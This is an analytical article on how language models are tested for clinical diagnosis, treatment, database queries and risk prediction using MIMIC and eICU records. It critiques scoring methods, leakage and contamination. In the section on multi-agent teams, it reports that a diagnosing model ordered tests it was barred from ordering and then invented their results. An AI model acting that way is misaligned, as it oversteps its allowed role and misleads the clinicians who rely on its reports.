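At each step, the model writes out its reasoning and then either requests information or gives a diagnosis and treatment plan. If it requests a physical examination, it receives the whole examination. For laboratory tests and imaging, it has to name the specific test or scan. A program looks up each laboratory test in a dictionary of synonyms and returns the first result from that admission. For imaging, it returns the earliest report for that type of scan and part of the body, and a repeated request returns the next one. If there is no result, the program reports this, and the model can request something else.

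A diagnosis counts as correct if the first disease the model names matches the recorded one, even if the wording is different but medically equivalent. For treatment, Hager and colleagues took the standard measures, such as antibiotics and fluids, from clinical guidelines. They expected the model to recommend an operation only if the patient had undergone it.

The study scored treatment only for patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly, which makes some of the results look better than they are. For example, 808 appendicitis patients had their appendix removed. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed 603 of them correctly and recommended the operation for 97.5% of those. If it failed to recommend surgery for the other 205, the figure for all 808 would be 73%.

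### The results from 2024

Three models completed the step-by-step test. Hager and colleagues also gave them all the relevant evidence at once, in a version called MIMIC-CDM-FI (for "full information"). The accuracies in this table are averages across the four diseases:

| Model | Correct with all the evidence | Correct step by step | Asked for the physical examination first | Recognised a high laboratory value |
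|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 97.1% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 53.1% | 24.1% |

Four physicians read 80 of the cases with all the evidence. Three German residents averaged 87.5%, and an American hospital doctor with 29 years of experience got 92.5%. On the same cases, these three models and two medical models scored 16 to 25 points below the physicians' average. No physician took the step-by-step version, so there is no human baseline for gathering information.

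The models often departed from guidelines, which recommend starting with a physical examination. OASST requested the key blood test for pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, which may partly explain why it diagnosed only 44.1% of them. The models also rarely recommended surgery for a perforated bowel or drainage of infected tissue around the pancreas. The results in the last column of the table are perhaps the most surprising, because the models were given the normal range and only had to identify whether a number was above it.

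Changing the order of the examination, laboratory results and imaging moved Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18.0 percentage points. The largest changes for OASST and WizardLM were 7.9 and 5.4 points. The models often did worse with more evidence. Llama 2 Chat did 21.6 points better on pancreatitis with only the history and laboratory results than with all the evidence, and 18.5 points better on cholecystitis with only the history and imaging. Because the combination that helped differed between the two diseases, a doctor would already have to suspect the right one to know which results to give the model.

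All five models tested were versions of Llama 2, which could read only about 2,400 words at a time, so the program had to make them summarise the evidence as they went along. Hager and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 because the data agreement barred them from sending MIMIC records to an outside company's servers. They concluded that language models were unfit to make clinical decisions alone. This was right for the models they tested, but their results are weak evidence about models several generations later.

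### Newer models in the same test

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues ran eight newer models on MIMIC-CDM. On half of the cases, accuracy ranged from 61.6% for o3-mini to 78.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 at 74.0% and DeepSeek-R1 at 74.9%.

The rise from OASST's 54.9% to 78.0% is smaller than it looks because the two scores were calculated differently. Bedi and colleagues counted every patient equally, while Hager and colleagues averaged the scores for the four diseases. Appendicitis is the most common and easiest condition in the test, so counting patients equally raises the score. A program that always answered "appendicitis" would get 25% by Hager's method and 40% by Bedi's. Given its published results, OASST would score between 53% and 68% by Bedi's method.

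Gemini's lead is therefore at least 10 points. Bedi and colleagues also used GPT-4o instead of a dictionary to look up the requested results, which may have made the results easier to get. Still, the patients and the basic task were the same, so most of the gain probably comes from better models. None of the eight models is current, and in August 2026 Chatrath and colleagues still listed the performance of newer frontier agents on MIMIC-CDM as an open question.

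The study mainly tested whether a team of models that divide the work does better than a single model. In each team, one agent requested tests, a second classified the laboratory values as high, normal or low, and a third made the diagnosis. On the other half of the cases, 26 such teams were about as accurate as the eight single models, although the teams were better at gathering and interpreting information.

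The team that used the best model for each job had an accuracy of 67.7%, compared with 77.4% for the best team and 75.6% for the best single model. Its information-gathering agent (GPT-4o) sometimes stopped before it had the essential results. Its diagnosing agent (Gemini 2.0 Flash) wasn't allowed to order tests, but it tried to anyway and then made up the results. This happened in 165 of 1,190 cases, compared with 5 for the best team.

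Bedi and colleagues call this an "optimization paradox" and blame poor coordination between the models. But they had chosen GPT-4o to gather information because it covered the most guideline-recommended kinds of test per test ordered. It ordered about six tests per patient and covered 64% of the recommended kinds. This measure favors models that stop early, and across all the systems it had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06), so GPT-4o may not have been the best model for gathering information. The invented results are a more serious finding, because a correct diagnosis can hide them, much as correct verdicts hid shortcuts in CliniCARE-Bench.

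### A sensible request with no result

Suppose a man arrives with fever, yellowish eyes and pain under his right ribs. The model requests an examination, liver tests and an ultrasound. His bilirubin, the pigment that turns the eyes yellow, is 3.5 mg/dL, about three times the upper limit of normal. The ultrasound shows gallstones, a thickened gallbladder wall and a slightly widened bile duct. Gallbladder inflammation (cholecystitis) is likely, but a stone may also be blocking the duct.

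The model then requests an MRCP, an MRI scan of the bile and pancreatic ducts. This is a sensible choice, but the man's doctors never ordered an MRCP. They removed his gallbladder the next morning and checked the duct with dye and X-rays during the operation. The program finds no MRCP report and prompts the model to try something else. This will happen often, because the dataset has only 227 MRCP reports for its 2,400 patients.

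The model gets no credit for requesting the scan. It loses the point if it then answers "infected bile duct", even though the scan could have ruled this out, and gets the point for "cholecystitis" even if it never considered the duct. The missing scan is also a clue that the doctors weren't very worried about the duct.

Hager and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that MIMIC-IV has everything the hospital collected, so the information needed for a diagnosis should be there. They add that a good system should cope when a scan is unavailable. The first argument holds only for how the doctors reached the diagnosis. They could see the patient, and in this case they also looked inside him. The second is reasonable, but a doctor knows whether a scan is unavailable because the scanner is broken or because a colleague thought it unnecessary, while the model isn't given the reason.

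*Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, a 2026 study that also uses MIMIC-CDM, notes the same gaps in the available tests. *Evolving Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) uses a second model, DiagGym, to fill such gaps with a plausible result for any test the agent requests. DiagGym might report a stone on the man's MRCP or report none. Nobody knows which is true, and the reference diagnosis stays the same either way. Invented results are therefore better for training a model than for scoring one.

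### Answers left in the record

A discharge summary can hint at the diagnosis even after the disease's name is removed, because doctors write it with hindsight. In the history, they may stress, for example, that the pain moved to the lower right, as it typically does in appendicitis. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, which used 15 cases from MIMIC-III, warns that the diagnosis can still be obvious from a cleaned summary.

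The radiology findings can nearly give the diagnosis. In 791 of the 957 appendicitis cases (82.7%), a report states that the appendix is dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. The radiologist has already done the hardest part, so the model only needs to request the scan and know what a swollen appendix means. This isn't strictly leakage, because emergency doctors read the same reports.

MIMIC-CDM also has no cut-off time for test results. The program returns the first result of each test from the whole admission, so if staff first ran a test on day 4, after an operation, the model receives the result as if it were available on arrival. A later scan report might mention a surgical drain or an absent gallbladder, which could hint at the diagnosis. This risk is greater in the full-information version, which includes every abdominal imaging report. Nobody has published a count of the affected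 cases, but test builders could remove the problem by dropping everything recorded after the first operation.

### Only four possible answers

The original instructions don't specify that there are only four possible diseases, but developers who work with these cases know this, and a model can learn it in training. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model on MIMIC-CDM to decide which tests to request. If a model's score rises after such training, it may have learned to choose better tests, or only to rule out diseases outside those four, such as kidney stones.

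Testing the trained model on patients with other causes of abdominal pain would help to separate the two. Hager and colleagues mixed patients with conditions such as gastritis and a hernia into the physicians' cases so that the physicians wouldn't notice the pattern, but left these patients out of the comparison. They also point out that the dataset can't be used to measure false alarms properly. A model that diagnoses appendicitis in everyone with pain on the lower right could send many healthy people to surgery and still score almost as well on this dataset.

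Some later studies make the task easier still. *BRIDGE* lists the four diseases in the instructions and supplies the history, examination and radiology reports, so the model doesn't have to gather any information and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. *MedGuideX* (2026) also gives the model all the evidence, for 1,000 cases split evenly between the diseases. Higher scores on these versions are not evidence of progress in step-by-step diagnosis.

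### MIRA and its comparison with physicians

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an agent that works in a simulated emergency department. It questions a virtual patient, played by a second language model that answers from the real patient's record. It can also order tests, prescribe drugs, plan operations and decide whether to admit the patient. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) reports more than 85,000 possible actions. *ClinVerse* (2026), a newer simulation with 150,000 cases, lists MIRA's test set as 574 MIMIC-IV cases prepared by experts.

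The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA made the right diagnosis in 88.9% of cases, across eight groups of diseases. On 311 of the cases, physicians worked under the same conditions:

| | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Four experienced specialists | 78.1% |
| Mixed group of specialists and residents | 71.1% |

This comparison is better evidence about gathering information than the physician comparison in MIMIC-CDM, because the doctors, like MIRA, had to ask questions and order tests. MIRA's lead can't come from an easier set of cases. It may come partly from the software, since choosing among 85,000 actions in an unfamiliar program is probably harder for a doctor than for an agent designed to use it. The doctors also worked in German emergency departments, while the patients and recorded diagnoses were American. There were also few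 doctors. Topol reports in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that the mixed group consisted of two specialists and two residents.

MIRA's scores can't be compared directly with those on MIMIC-CDM. MIRA diagnosed 98.6% of appendicitis cases and OASST diagnosed 82.0%, but MIRA could question a virtual patient and OASST could not. MIRA's developers say the virtual patient may have given more structured answers than real emergency patients do. They also can't rule out that the models behind MIRA, GPT-4o and o1-preview, had seen MIMIC-IV in training. MIRA was less accurate on diseases outside the abdomen, at 72.4% for pneumonia and 77.6% for urinary tract infections, so the overall score depends heavily on which diseases are included.

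Specialists who didn't know whether a plan came from MIRA or a doctor found no dangerous drug interactions in MIRA's plans. MIRA admitted every patient who needed to be in hospital, but its recommendations departed from best practice for a small share of patients. Because other doctors reviewed the plans, a sensible alternative to the recorded treatment could still get a good rating.

### ClinEnv and decisions during a hospital stay

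MIMIC-CDM and MIRA's test both cover the start of a patient's care, while *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows the patient through the whole admission. It divides 3,509 MIMIC-IV admissions into 9,297 stages, each ending in one or more decisions that the real doctors made. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the decisions from the discharge summary and located them in the timeline, and the drug names and diagnosis codes came from the hospital's tables. Before each decision, the tested model can question four agents that play the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and an archive of earlier summaries.

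The program specifies which types of decision the model must make and how many of each. This makes the task easier, because the model never has to decide whether the patient needs a new drug. The number of answers always matches the number requested, so the score is the average credit per answer, from 0 to 1.

A drug earns partial credit if it resembles the one the doctors chose. Suppose the invented woman with septic shock had received the antibiotic ceftriaxone. A model that starts ceftriaxone gets 1 point, and one that starts cefepime, a closely related drug, gets 0.6. Piperacillin-tazobactam gets only 0.3 because it belongs to a different class, although doctors often use it for septic shock. Stopping ceftriaxone gets 0.

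These are the results for four of the seven models. The last column gives the share of laboratory requests for which that stage had no result:

| Model | All decisions | Diagnoses | Drugs | Requests with no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.511 | 0.097 | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.254 | 0.438 | 0.085 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.226 | 0.366 | 0.101 | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.228 | 0.386 | 0.087 | 73% |

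GPT-5.4 is far newer than the models behind MIRA, so its low score is mainly due to a harder task and stricter marking. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable alternative to the recorded treatment can be marked wrong, as in other tests scored this way. The diagnosis scores may also be low because the published list of what the four agents can see omits scan reports, which were the most useful evidence for three of the four diseases in MIMIC-CDM.

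ClinEnv also penalises requests for tests that nobody performed. The laboratory agent returns nothing, and the cost of tests that the record doesn't support counts as waste. The agent also has no result yet for a test that staff ran only in the next stage, even if ordering it sooner would have been better care. All the models faced the same records, so the gap between 14% and 73% is still informative, but it measures how well they anticipated the doctors' orders as much as how sensible their requests were.

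GPT-5.4's score on treatment decisions fell from 0.21 at the first decision stage to below 0.03 at the fourth, while the number of questions it asked rose from about four per stage to more than fifty. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by their clinical reasoning rather than by access to information. That seems too strong, because GPT-5.4 obtained 89% of the important facts that the nurse had but only 25% of those from the laboratory, so it often made decisions without most of the laboratory evidence. ClinEnv also has a mode that shows the model all the information up to the decision, and comparing scores in the two modes would test the conclusion more directly.

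### CliBench and a wider range of diseases

*CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) includes patients from 21 hospital services, including general surgery and heart surgery. In four separate tasks, the model lists the discharge diagnoses and chooses the first procedures, laboratory tests and drugs after admission. It can't request more information. For the diagnoses, it receives the admission record, the laboratory and radiology results from the whole stay, and the patient's diagnosis codes from the previous admission.

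Ma and colleagues ask models only for the first set of orders, because later orders depend on earlier results and the record shows only the sequence the doctors followed. They therefore don't have to supply results for tests that nobody did. But a sensible test that the doctors didn't order still counts as an error, so the same problem would arise if a model ordered an MRCP on arrival for the man with the widened bile duct.

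To prevent leakage, the researchers removed the parts of each discharge summary that describe later events. They refined the removal program on 1,000 records, and an expert in clinical language processing then checked every admission record in the test set. This is more careful than a keyword search, though the remaining text may still reflect hindsight.

The meaning of a high CliBench score depends on how specific the model's diagnoses had to be. At the broadest level, the model only has to pick the right chapter of disease codes out of 21. Sepsis and tuberculosis are both in the chapter on infections, so a model that confused them would get full credit. The next level has 283 groups, and the most detailed requires the exact billing code. A model can also raise its score without diagnosing anything, by copying chronic diseases such as diabetes from the previous admission's list. CliBench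 covers far more of medicine than MIMIC-CDM, but a better test of diagnosis would score only the conditions new to that admission.

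## Tests of database queries and risk estimates

In tests of diagnosis and treatment, a model can lose points because the patient's doctors chose a different but equally good plan. This is less of a problem in tests of database queries and risk estimates, because a program can calculate the reference answers from the tables. In a query test, the model searches the database to answer a question, such as how many patients with asthma later returned to the hospital. In a risk test, it estimates the risk of an event such as death, and the record shows whether the event happened.

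### From a question to a query

Researchers search databases like MIMIC-IV with SQL, a language for selecting, joining and counting table rows. One question in *EHR-Complex*, a test from June 2026, concerns patients who had laboratory test number 50820, which measures the acidity (pH) of the blood. The model has to find the five diagnosis codes that the largest number of these patients had in the same admission. A query like this one answers it:

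```
SELECT icd_code, icd_version,
       COUNT(DISTINCT dx.subject_id) AS patients
FROM diagnoses_icd AS dx
JOIN labevents AS lab USING (hadm_id)
WHERE lab.itemid = 50820
GROUP BY icd_code, icd_version
ORDER BY patients DESC
LIMIT 5;
```

The `JOIN` line pairs each laboratory result with every diagnosis from the same admission, and the `WHERE` line keeps only the pH tests. The program then groups the pairs by diagnosis code, counts the different patients in each group and returns the five largest groups.

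One of the tested models wrote nearly the same query but used `COUNT(*)`, which counts pairs instead of patients. Suppose a man with respiratory failure had 12 pH tests, and two women with high cholesterol had one each. His diagnosis gets a count of 12 and theirs gets 2, although more patients had high cholesterol. On the real data, the two ways of counting gave these lists:

| Rank | Counting patients (right) | Counting pairs (wrong) |
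|---|---|---|
| 1 | High blood fats | Anaemia from blood loss |
| 2 | High blood pressure (ICD-9 code) | High blood fats |
| 3 | High blood pressure (ICD-10 code) | Respiratory failure |
| 4 | Past smoking | High blood pressure (ICD-9 code) |
| 5 | Acute kidney failure | Too much acid in the blood |

The wrong list looks plausible because staff often check blood pH in patients who are struggling to breathe. The database also gave no error message. The right list includes high blood pressure twice because the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 left it with two codes. A doctor would treat the two codes as one condition, but a model that combined them would be marked wrong.

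### From single queries to agents

EHRSQL, from 2022, is the best-known early test of this kind and uses MIMIC-III and eICU. Its questions come from hospital staff, and many depend on time, such as what changed since the last visit. The model writes one query and does not receive the result. EHRSQL cuts each database down to fewer than 1,000 patients to keep the task manageable. It has 1,122 test questions for MIMIC-III and 611 for eICU.

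EHRAgent (2024) let the model work more like a human analyst, writing code, running it, reading the result or error message, and trying again. FHIR-AgentBench (2025), whose team included EHRSQL's lead author and two of MIMIC's makers, uses FHIR, a standard format that hospital systems use to exchange records. An agent has to follow links from one record to the next instead of joining tables, so having memorized MIMIC's table names should help it less.

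*EHR-Complex* reports that current models answer nearly every question in the older tests correctly, even over repeated runs. Its own 3,915 test questions are harder. They cover all 31 tables and 365,000 patients of MIMIC-IV, and the average reference query has about 32 parts (joins, conditions, counts and so on), compared with 11 in EHRSQL. The agent gets a description of the tables and can run SQL or Python code up to 50 times, and its answer must match the reference answer exactly to count as correct.

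These are the shares of correct answers for six of the models, averaged over six subjects such as laboratory results and drugs:

| Model | Questions about one patient | Questions about a group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 41% | 63% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85% | 40% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83% | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 25% | 47% |
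| GPT-4o | 44% | 17% | 31% |

Questions about groups are harder because a small mistake in reading one patient's timeline gets repeated for everyone. One task was to count the patients whose first hospital stay included a certain bowel condition and a kidney test, and who had a culture or similar test during their second stay. The model treated the first stay with both the condition and the kidney test as the patient's first stay, even if the patient had earlier stays. It counted 771 patients, and the right answer was 250.

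The models are also inconsistent. The strongest ones got about 62% of a sample of questions right on a single run, but fewer than 53% right on all four runs.

### How much of this is medicine

A model can fail these questions by making a medical error or by misusing the database. To find out which is more common, *EHR-Complex* sorted 3,814 failures by two models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing most of the sorting. For GPT-4.1, 41% of failures were faulty query logic, such as counting pairs instead of patients, and 32% were wrong code numbers. For Kimi-K2.5, 38% were misreadings of the question, the largest group, and 29% were wrong code numbers.

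Models mostly get code numbers wrong because they don't know the database. MIMIC-IV stores the diabetes code 250.00 as 25000, so a search for 250.00 finds no patients. In another case, a model found codes for ileus, a bowel that has stopped moving, in both ICD-9 and ICD-10. It then searched with only the ICD-10 codes and missed most of the patients from before the switch to ICD-10.

Some of the cases classed as misreading the question are arguable, though this kind of error sounds more like a failure of medical judgement. For a question about the most common "last care units" during a second admission, the model listed intensive care units, while the reference answer lists ordinary wards. MIMIC-IV's table of ICU stays has a column called `last_careunit`, so the model's reading was defensible.

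Another question was how many patients with a particular asthma code later had a certain hormone test and a prescription for acetaminophen. The model answered 33, and the reference answer was 15. The model wrongly included other asthma codes. It also counted every drug whose name contains "acetaminophen", which would include combination painkillers, while the reference query matches only the exact name. A doctor who wanted to know who had received the drug might prefer the model's broader match.

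The researchers generated that question, like the others in the test, rather than collecting it from hospital staff. A program linked events from patients' records into chains, and a language model turned each chain into a query. The researchers then varied the patients, codes and wording in 796 such templates to produce some 52,000 questions. Reviewers checked 500 of the questions that four strong models had all failed, and judged 95% of the 500 valid. But the reviewers saw the reference query next to each question, which makes the intended meaning look more obvious than it is to a model that sees only the question.

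The clearest sign that database skills matter comes from a training experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 6,000 successful runs by Kimi-K2.5, and its score rose from 36% to 55%. Training on those runs mainly improves a model's ability to join the right tables and look up codes, and would do little for its ability to recognise septic shock.

In *EHRStruct*, Yang, Zhao and Shen tried to test data handling separately from medical reasoning. They gave 20 models 11 tasks, each with 100 questions from eICU and 100 from Synthea, a program that generates invented patients. Seven tasks require only data handling, such as finding a value or adding up costs. The other four also require medical knowledge, such as judging a diagnosis or choosing a treatment. On the invented patients, Gemini 2.5 got 98% right on one lookup task and 100% on both arithmetic tasks. No model had an AUROC above 0.59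 on the medical tasks, which could be luck with only 100 questions per task. The paper reports a similar pattern on eICU.

EHRMaster, a system that lets the model write code when code would help, improved arithmetic much more than diagnosis. It raised the older Gemini 1.5's scores on the two arithmetic tasks from 19% and 16% to 100%, but the model's AUROC on one diagnostic task rose only from 0.56 to 0.62.

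The low medical scores may be partly due to the data. An invented patient's laboratory values are related to the patient's disease only if somebody programmed the relationship, so there may have been little for the models to find. The experiment is better evidence that table handling is a separate skill, which tools can largely supply, than that the models lack medical knowledge.

### Turning rows into text

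A language model needs a patient's table rows as text to estimate risk, and the conversion can lose information. *Revisiting the MIMIC-IV Benchmark* (Lovon-Melgarejo, Ben-Haddi and colleagues, 2025) used a template with one sentence for each kind of data and averaged each measurement over the whole period. The invented woman's creatinine values of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.3 would become "1.667 for Creatinine". The text would be the same for a patient whose creatinine fell from 2.3 to 1.6 to 1.1 as their kidneys recovered.

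The template includes details a doctor would ignore. The published sample gives the average heart rate and then, in the same style, the average setting of the heart rate alarm. The small models in the study could read only 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), so the program cut off the rest. This sometimes removed drugs and procedures, which a doctor would want to see, because they came near the end.

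None of this lowered the scores much. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted death with an AUROC of 0.87 from the list of diagnoses alone and 0.88 from all the inputs. The diagnoses are billing codes, although the paper describes them as made on admission, so the high score probably comes from the same leakage that Ramadan and colleagues measured.

In *MILM*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided averages by giving the model a line for every measurement, with its time, name and value. They also ran a version of the check suggested earlier for clues from doctors' orders. They deleted all the values and note texts and trained a model on only the names and times of the tests and notes. On both MIMIC-IV and eICU, it still predicted death and length of stay far better than the same model without this training.

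Chung and colleagues also tested how much models gain from lab results that were not yet available at the time of prediction. MIMIC-IV records both when staff took a blood sample and when the result reached the database. Most studies apply their cutoff to the sample time, so a model predicting at 24 hours can be given results that arrived at hour 25. When Chung and colleagues removed these late results, the AUROC for predicting death on MIMIC-IV fell from 0.813 to 0.795. When they removed the late values but kept the fact that someone had ordered the test, it was 0.803. These differences are small, but about as large as many of the improvements that papers report.

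Adding explanation to the prompt can make a model's predictions better or worse. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024) added units, normal ranges and an example. GPT-4o's AUROC for predicting death on MIMIC-IV rose from 0.77 to 0.86, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 0.71 to 0.62.

### Language models against conventional ones

Researchers compare language models' risk estimates with those from APACHE and from conventional models trained on the datasets themselves. The second comparison depends heavily on how many patients the conventional model was trained on. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the best conventional model, a neural network called AdaCare, had an AUROC of 0.943 for predicting death after training on the full dataset. GPT-4o scored 0.860 with no training on the task. When AdaCare was trained on only ten patients, it scored 0.800, but the test set was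 small enough that the difference from GPT-4o could be due to chance.

The same study reports much higher scores from notes than from tables. With notes, DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.976, and Gemma-3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, reached 0.966. If those notes included discharge summaries, the models may simply have read how the case ended.

One of the newest comparisons is by Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*. Their model gives a probability directly, without writing any text. They tested it on MIMIC-IV against XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees, which they trained on up to 1,000 patients' records per task:

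| Outcome to predict | MedJev | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.926 | 0.902 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.684 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 0.688 | 0.719 |
| Admission, predicted on arrival in the emergency department | 0.745 | 0.809 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 0.742 | 0.824 |

The language model did best only at predicting death, and that lead could be due to chance. It also had some advantages on that task. About 2% of patients died, so 1,000 training records contain about 22 deaths, compared with nearly 6,000 in the full training data. Lee and colleagues had also adapted MedJev on MIMIC-IV's notes, which may have included the discharge summaries of patients in the test. Qwen3.5-9B, the model MedJev was built from, scored 0.899.

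XGBoost won most clearly at predicting admission from the emergency department. Lee and colleagues suggest that death depends mostly on how ill the patient is, while admission also depends on the hospital's policies and free beds. A program trained on local records can learn those local patterns, so predicting admission is a poor test of medical judgement, even though admission is a decision doctors make.

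MedJev also greatly overestimated the risk of death, giving patients an average risk of 31% when only 2.6% of them died. The AUROC doesn't reflect this error. A simple formula fitted to 50 patients with known outcomes corrected most of it.

Chung and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same records, which is a fairer comparison. Their language model has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For death among ICU patients in MIMIC-IV, it scored 0.813, and the best network that wasn't built on a large language model scored 0.779. On eICU, a conventional network was slightly ahead, at 0.730 compared with 0.725. One possible reason is that MIMIC-IV has free text and eICU has almost none, so the language model had less to gain from its knowledge of language. (Their scores for death are lower than MedJev's partly because ICU patients are harder to rank. Most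 people admitted to a hospital are clearly not dying.)

In *EHR-R1*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on millions of examples from MIMIC-IV. Its average AUROC across 18 risk tasks from the same source was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the best language model without that training. The comparison included only language models, so it doesn't show whether XGBoost would have done as well with the same examples.

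So far, language models are most useful for predicting risk when few patients with known outcomes are available. When many are available, a conventional model such as XGBoost usually ranks patients from structured data about as well as a language model, or better. Conventional models do this without clinical reasoning, so ranking patients well does not show that a language model reasons clinically.

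### Revising an estimate

ICU data arrive hour by hour, so risk estimates can also test how a model revises a judgement. RealICU compared models' changing assessments with labels physicians assigned in hindsight. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used recorded events instead. They selected 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients who first went on a ventilator 12 to 72 hours into their ICU stay. They matched each with a patient of the same sex and similar age in the same unit who had no record of invasive ventilation.

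The test used snapshots of each patient's record at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, leaving out any from after ventilation began. This gave 6,580 snapshots. For each one, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours, once from the patient's data alone and once with its own previous assessment added.

When the main model, Qwen3-8B, was shown its earlier assessment, its error rose in 46.20% of the 4,580 follow-up snapshots, fell in 30.28% and stayed the same in the rest. Its average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. The average error also rose in the other seven models, by as little as 0.4 points. Qwen3-8B, the source of the best-known figures, had the largest increase. In a second set of 2,000 patients, for whom the model predicted the need for drugs to raise blood pressure, the split was almost the same (46.7% rose and 28.8% fell).

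The study's measure of error makes these results hard to interpret. The error is the distance between the estimate and what later happened, with ventilation counting as 100% and no ventilation as 0%. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30%, and the model correctly raises its estimate from 10% to 30%. Seven out of ten such patients will not need a ventilator, and the correction counts as harmful for all seven. Later outcomes can show whether a set of estimates was right on average, but not whether a particular revision was reasonable at the time.

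Seeing the earlier assessment also raised the estimates by 9.5 points on average. Fewer than half of the snapshots can have been followed by ventilation within 24 hours, because half came from the matched patients and some of the others came too early. Raising every estimate therefore adds more error than it removes. If 31% of the follow-up snapshots had the outcome, the same rise for every patient would increase the average error by 9.5 × (0.69 − 0.31) = 3.6 points, which is the entire reported increase. A uniform rise would still be a fault, but a simpler one than failing to follow the evidence.

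The main model also performed the task very poorly. Its AUROC was 0.545 without the earlier assessment and 0.541 with it, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its average squared error was 0.281 at best, worse than the 0.25 that a program would get by always answering 50%. Matching makes the task harder by removing age, sex and unit as clues, but the study doesn't test a conventional model on the same snapshots, so it is unclear how accurate predictions from this data could be.

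A second experiment is more convincing because its main result doesn't depend on what happened later. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data the same and changed only the number the model saw as its previous estimate. Raising that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.18 points. The current data already covered the previous 24 hours, which included the patient's entire ICU stay up to that point. The earlier estimate added almost no information, so a good reasoner should have given it little weight. However, the instructions told the model to keep or revise its previous assessment, which could have led it to start from the old number.

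Zeng and Zhang also invented new measurements to test the model's response. Its risk estimate rose by 45 points when breathing became much worse and fell by 26 when breathing improved by a similar amount. They treat this difference as a bias towards bad news, and some of it remained after they allowed for how far each estimate could move. But the two changes may not be equally strong evidence. Blood oxygen can fall from 95% to a dangerous 88%, but it can't rise from 95% by the same amount because the scale stops at 100%.

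Telling Qwen3-8B to look at the current evidence before anything else did not make its revisions more accurate. Warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong increased the share of snapshots with a larger error by about 4 percentage points. A rule that accepted a revision only when the breathing measurements clearly supported it did better, but it kept 258 of 3,503 revisions (about 7%).

Zeng and Zhang tested eight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and turned off Qwen3-8B's written reasoning. Larger models didn't consistently do better. The effect shrank with model size in the Qwen and Mistral models but grew slightly with size in the two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine. The study doesn't show whether the best current models, which are far stronger, would rely as heavily on their own earlier estimates.

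## Whether a score carries over to new patients

Hospitals use models on new patients, so a test score matters mainly as a prediction of how well a model will do on them. Scores on MIMIC and eICU may be too high because the model's training data may have included the test patients' records, and because new patients may differ from those in the datasets. MIMIC's patients were treated at a Boston hospital up to 2022, and eICU's at multiple hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

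### How a model could have seen the records

Prior exposure, also called contamination, means that a model was trained on the test data or on text derived from it. PhysioNet's access rules keep most of the records off the open web, but the records can still reach a training set.

The simplest route is for approved researchers to deliberately train a model on the data, which is permitted. Liao and colleagues did this with MIMIC-IV for EHR-R1. Technology companies that develop healthcare algorithms also often use PhysioNet, according to ICT&health's *How PhysioNet helped transform global health research*. PhysioNet's data use agreement allows only lawful scientific research, so a company that used the notes to train a commercial chatbot would probably breach it.

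Researchers may also have pasted notes into an online chatbot whose provider keeps conversations and trains on them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and PhysioNet published its first notice about such services in April 2023, after users asked what was allowed.

Papers also make some cases public by printing them as examples, and programmers sometimes upload test items with their code. According to PhysioNet's page for MIMIC-IV, 5,673 publications cite the dataset, so even rare leaks could add up. PhysioNet also offers a small demo of MIMIC-IV that anyone can download without an account.

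How training on MIMIC affects a model's score depends on what the model learned. If it learned that "AVSS" means no fever and stable vital signs, it will read this hospital's notes better, which is a real skill. But a model that memorised that a particular patient died on day 6 can answer a question about her survival without reasoning. Every user of MIMIC-IV gets the same patient numbers and shifted dates, so an admission in 2161 strongly suggests that a record comes from MIMIC. The exact date and laboratory values could then identify the patient.

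### What researchers have measured

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, compared how often abbreviations appear in MIMIC-IV's discharge summaries and in text collections that developers use to train open models. These are four of their examples, with Dolma as the text collection:

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Uses in MIMIC-IV summaries | Estimated documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
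| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 6,457 | 1 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 82,950 | 111,475 |

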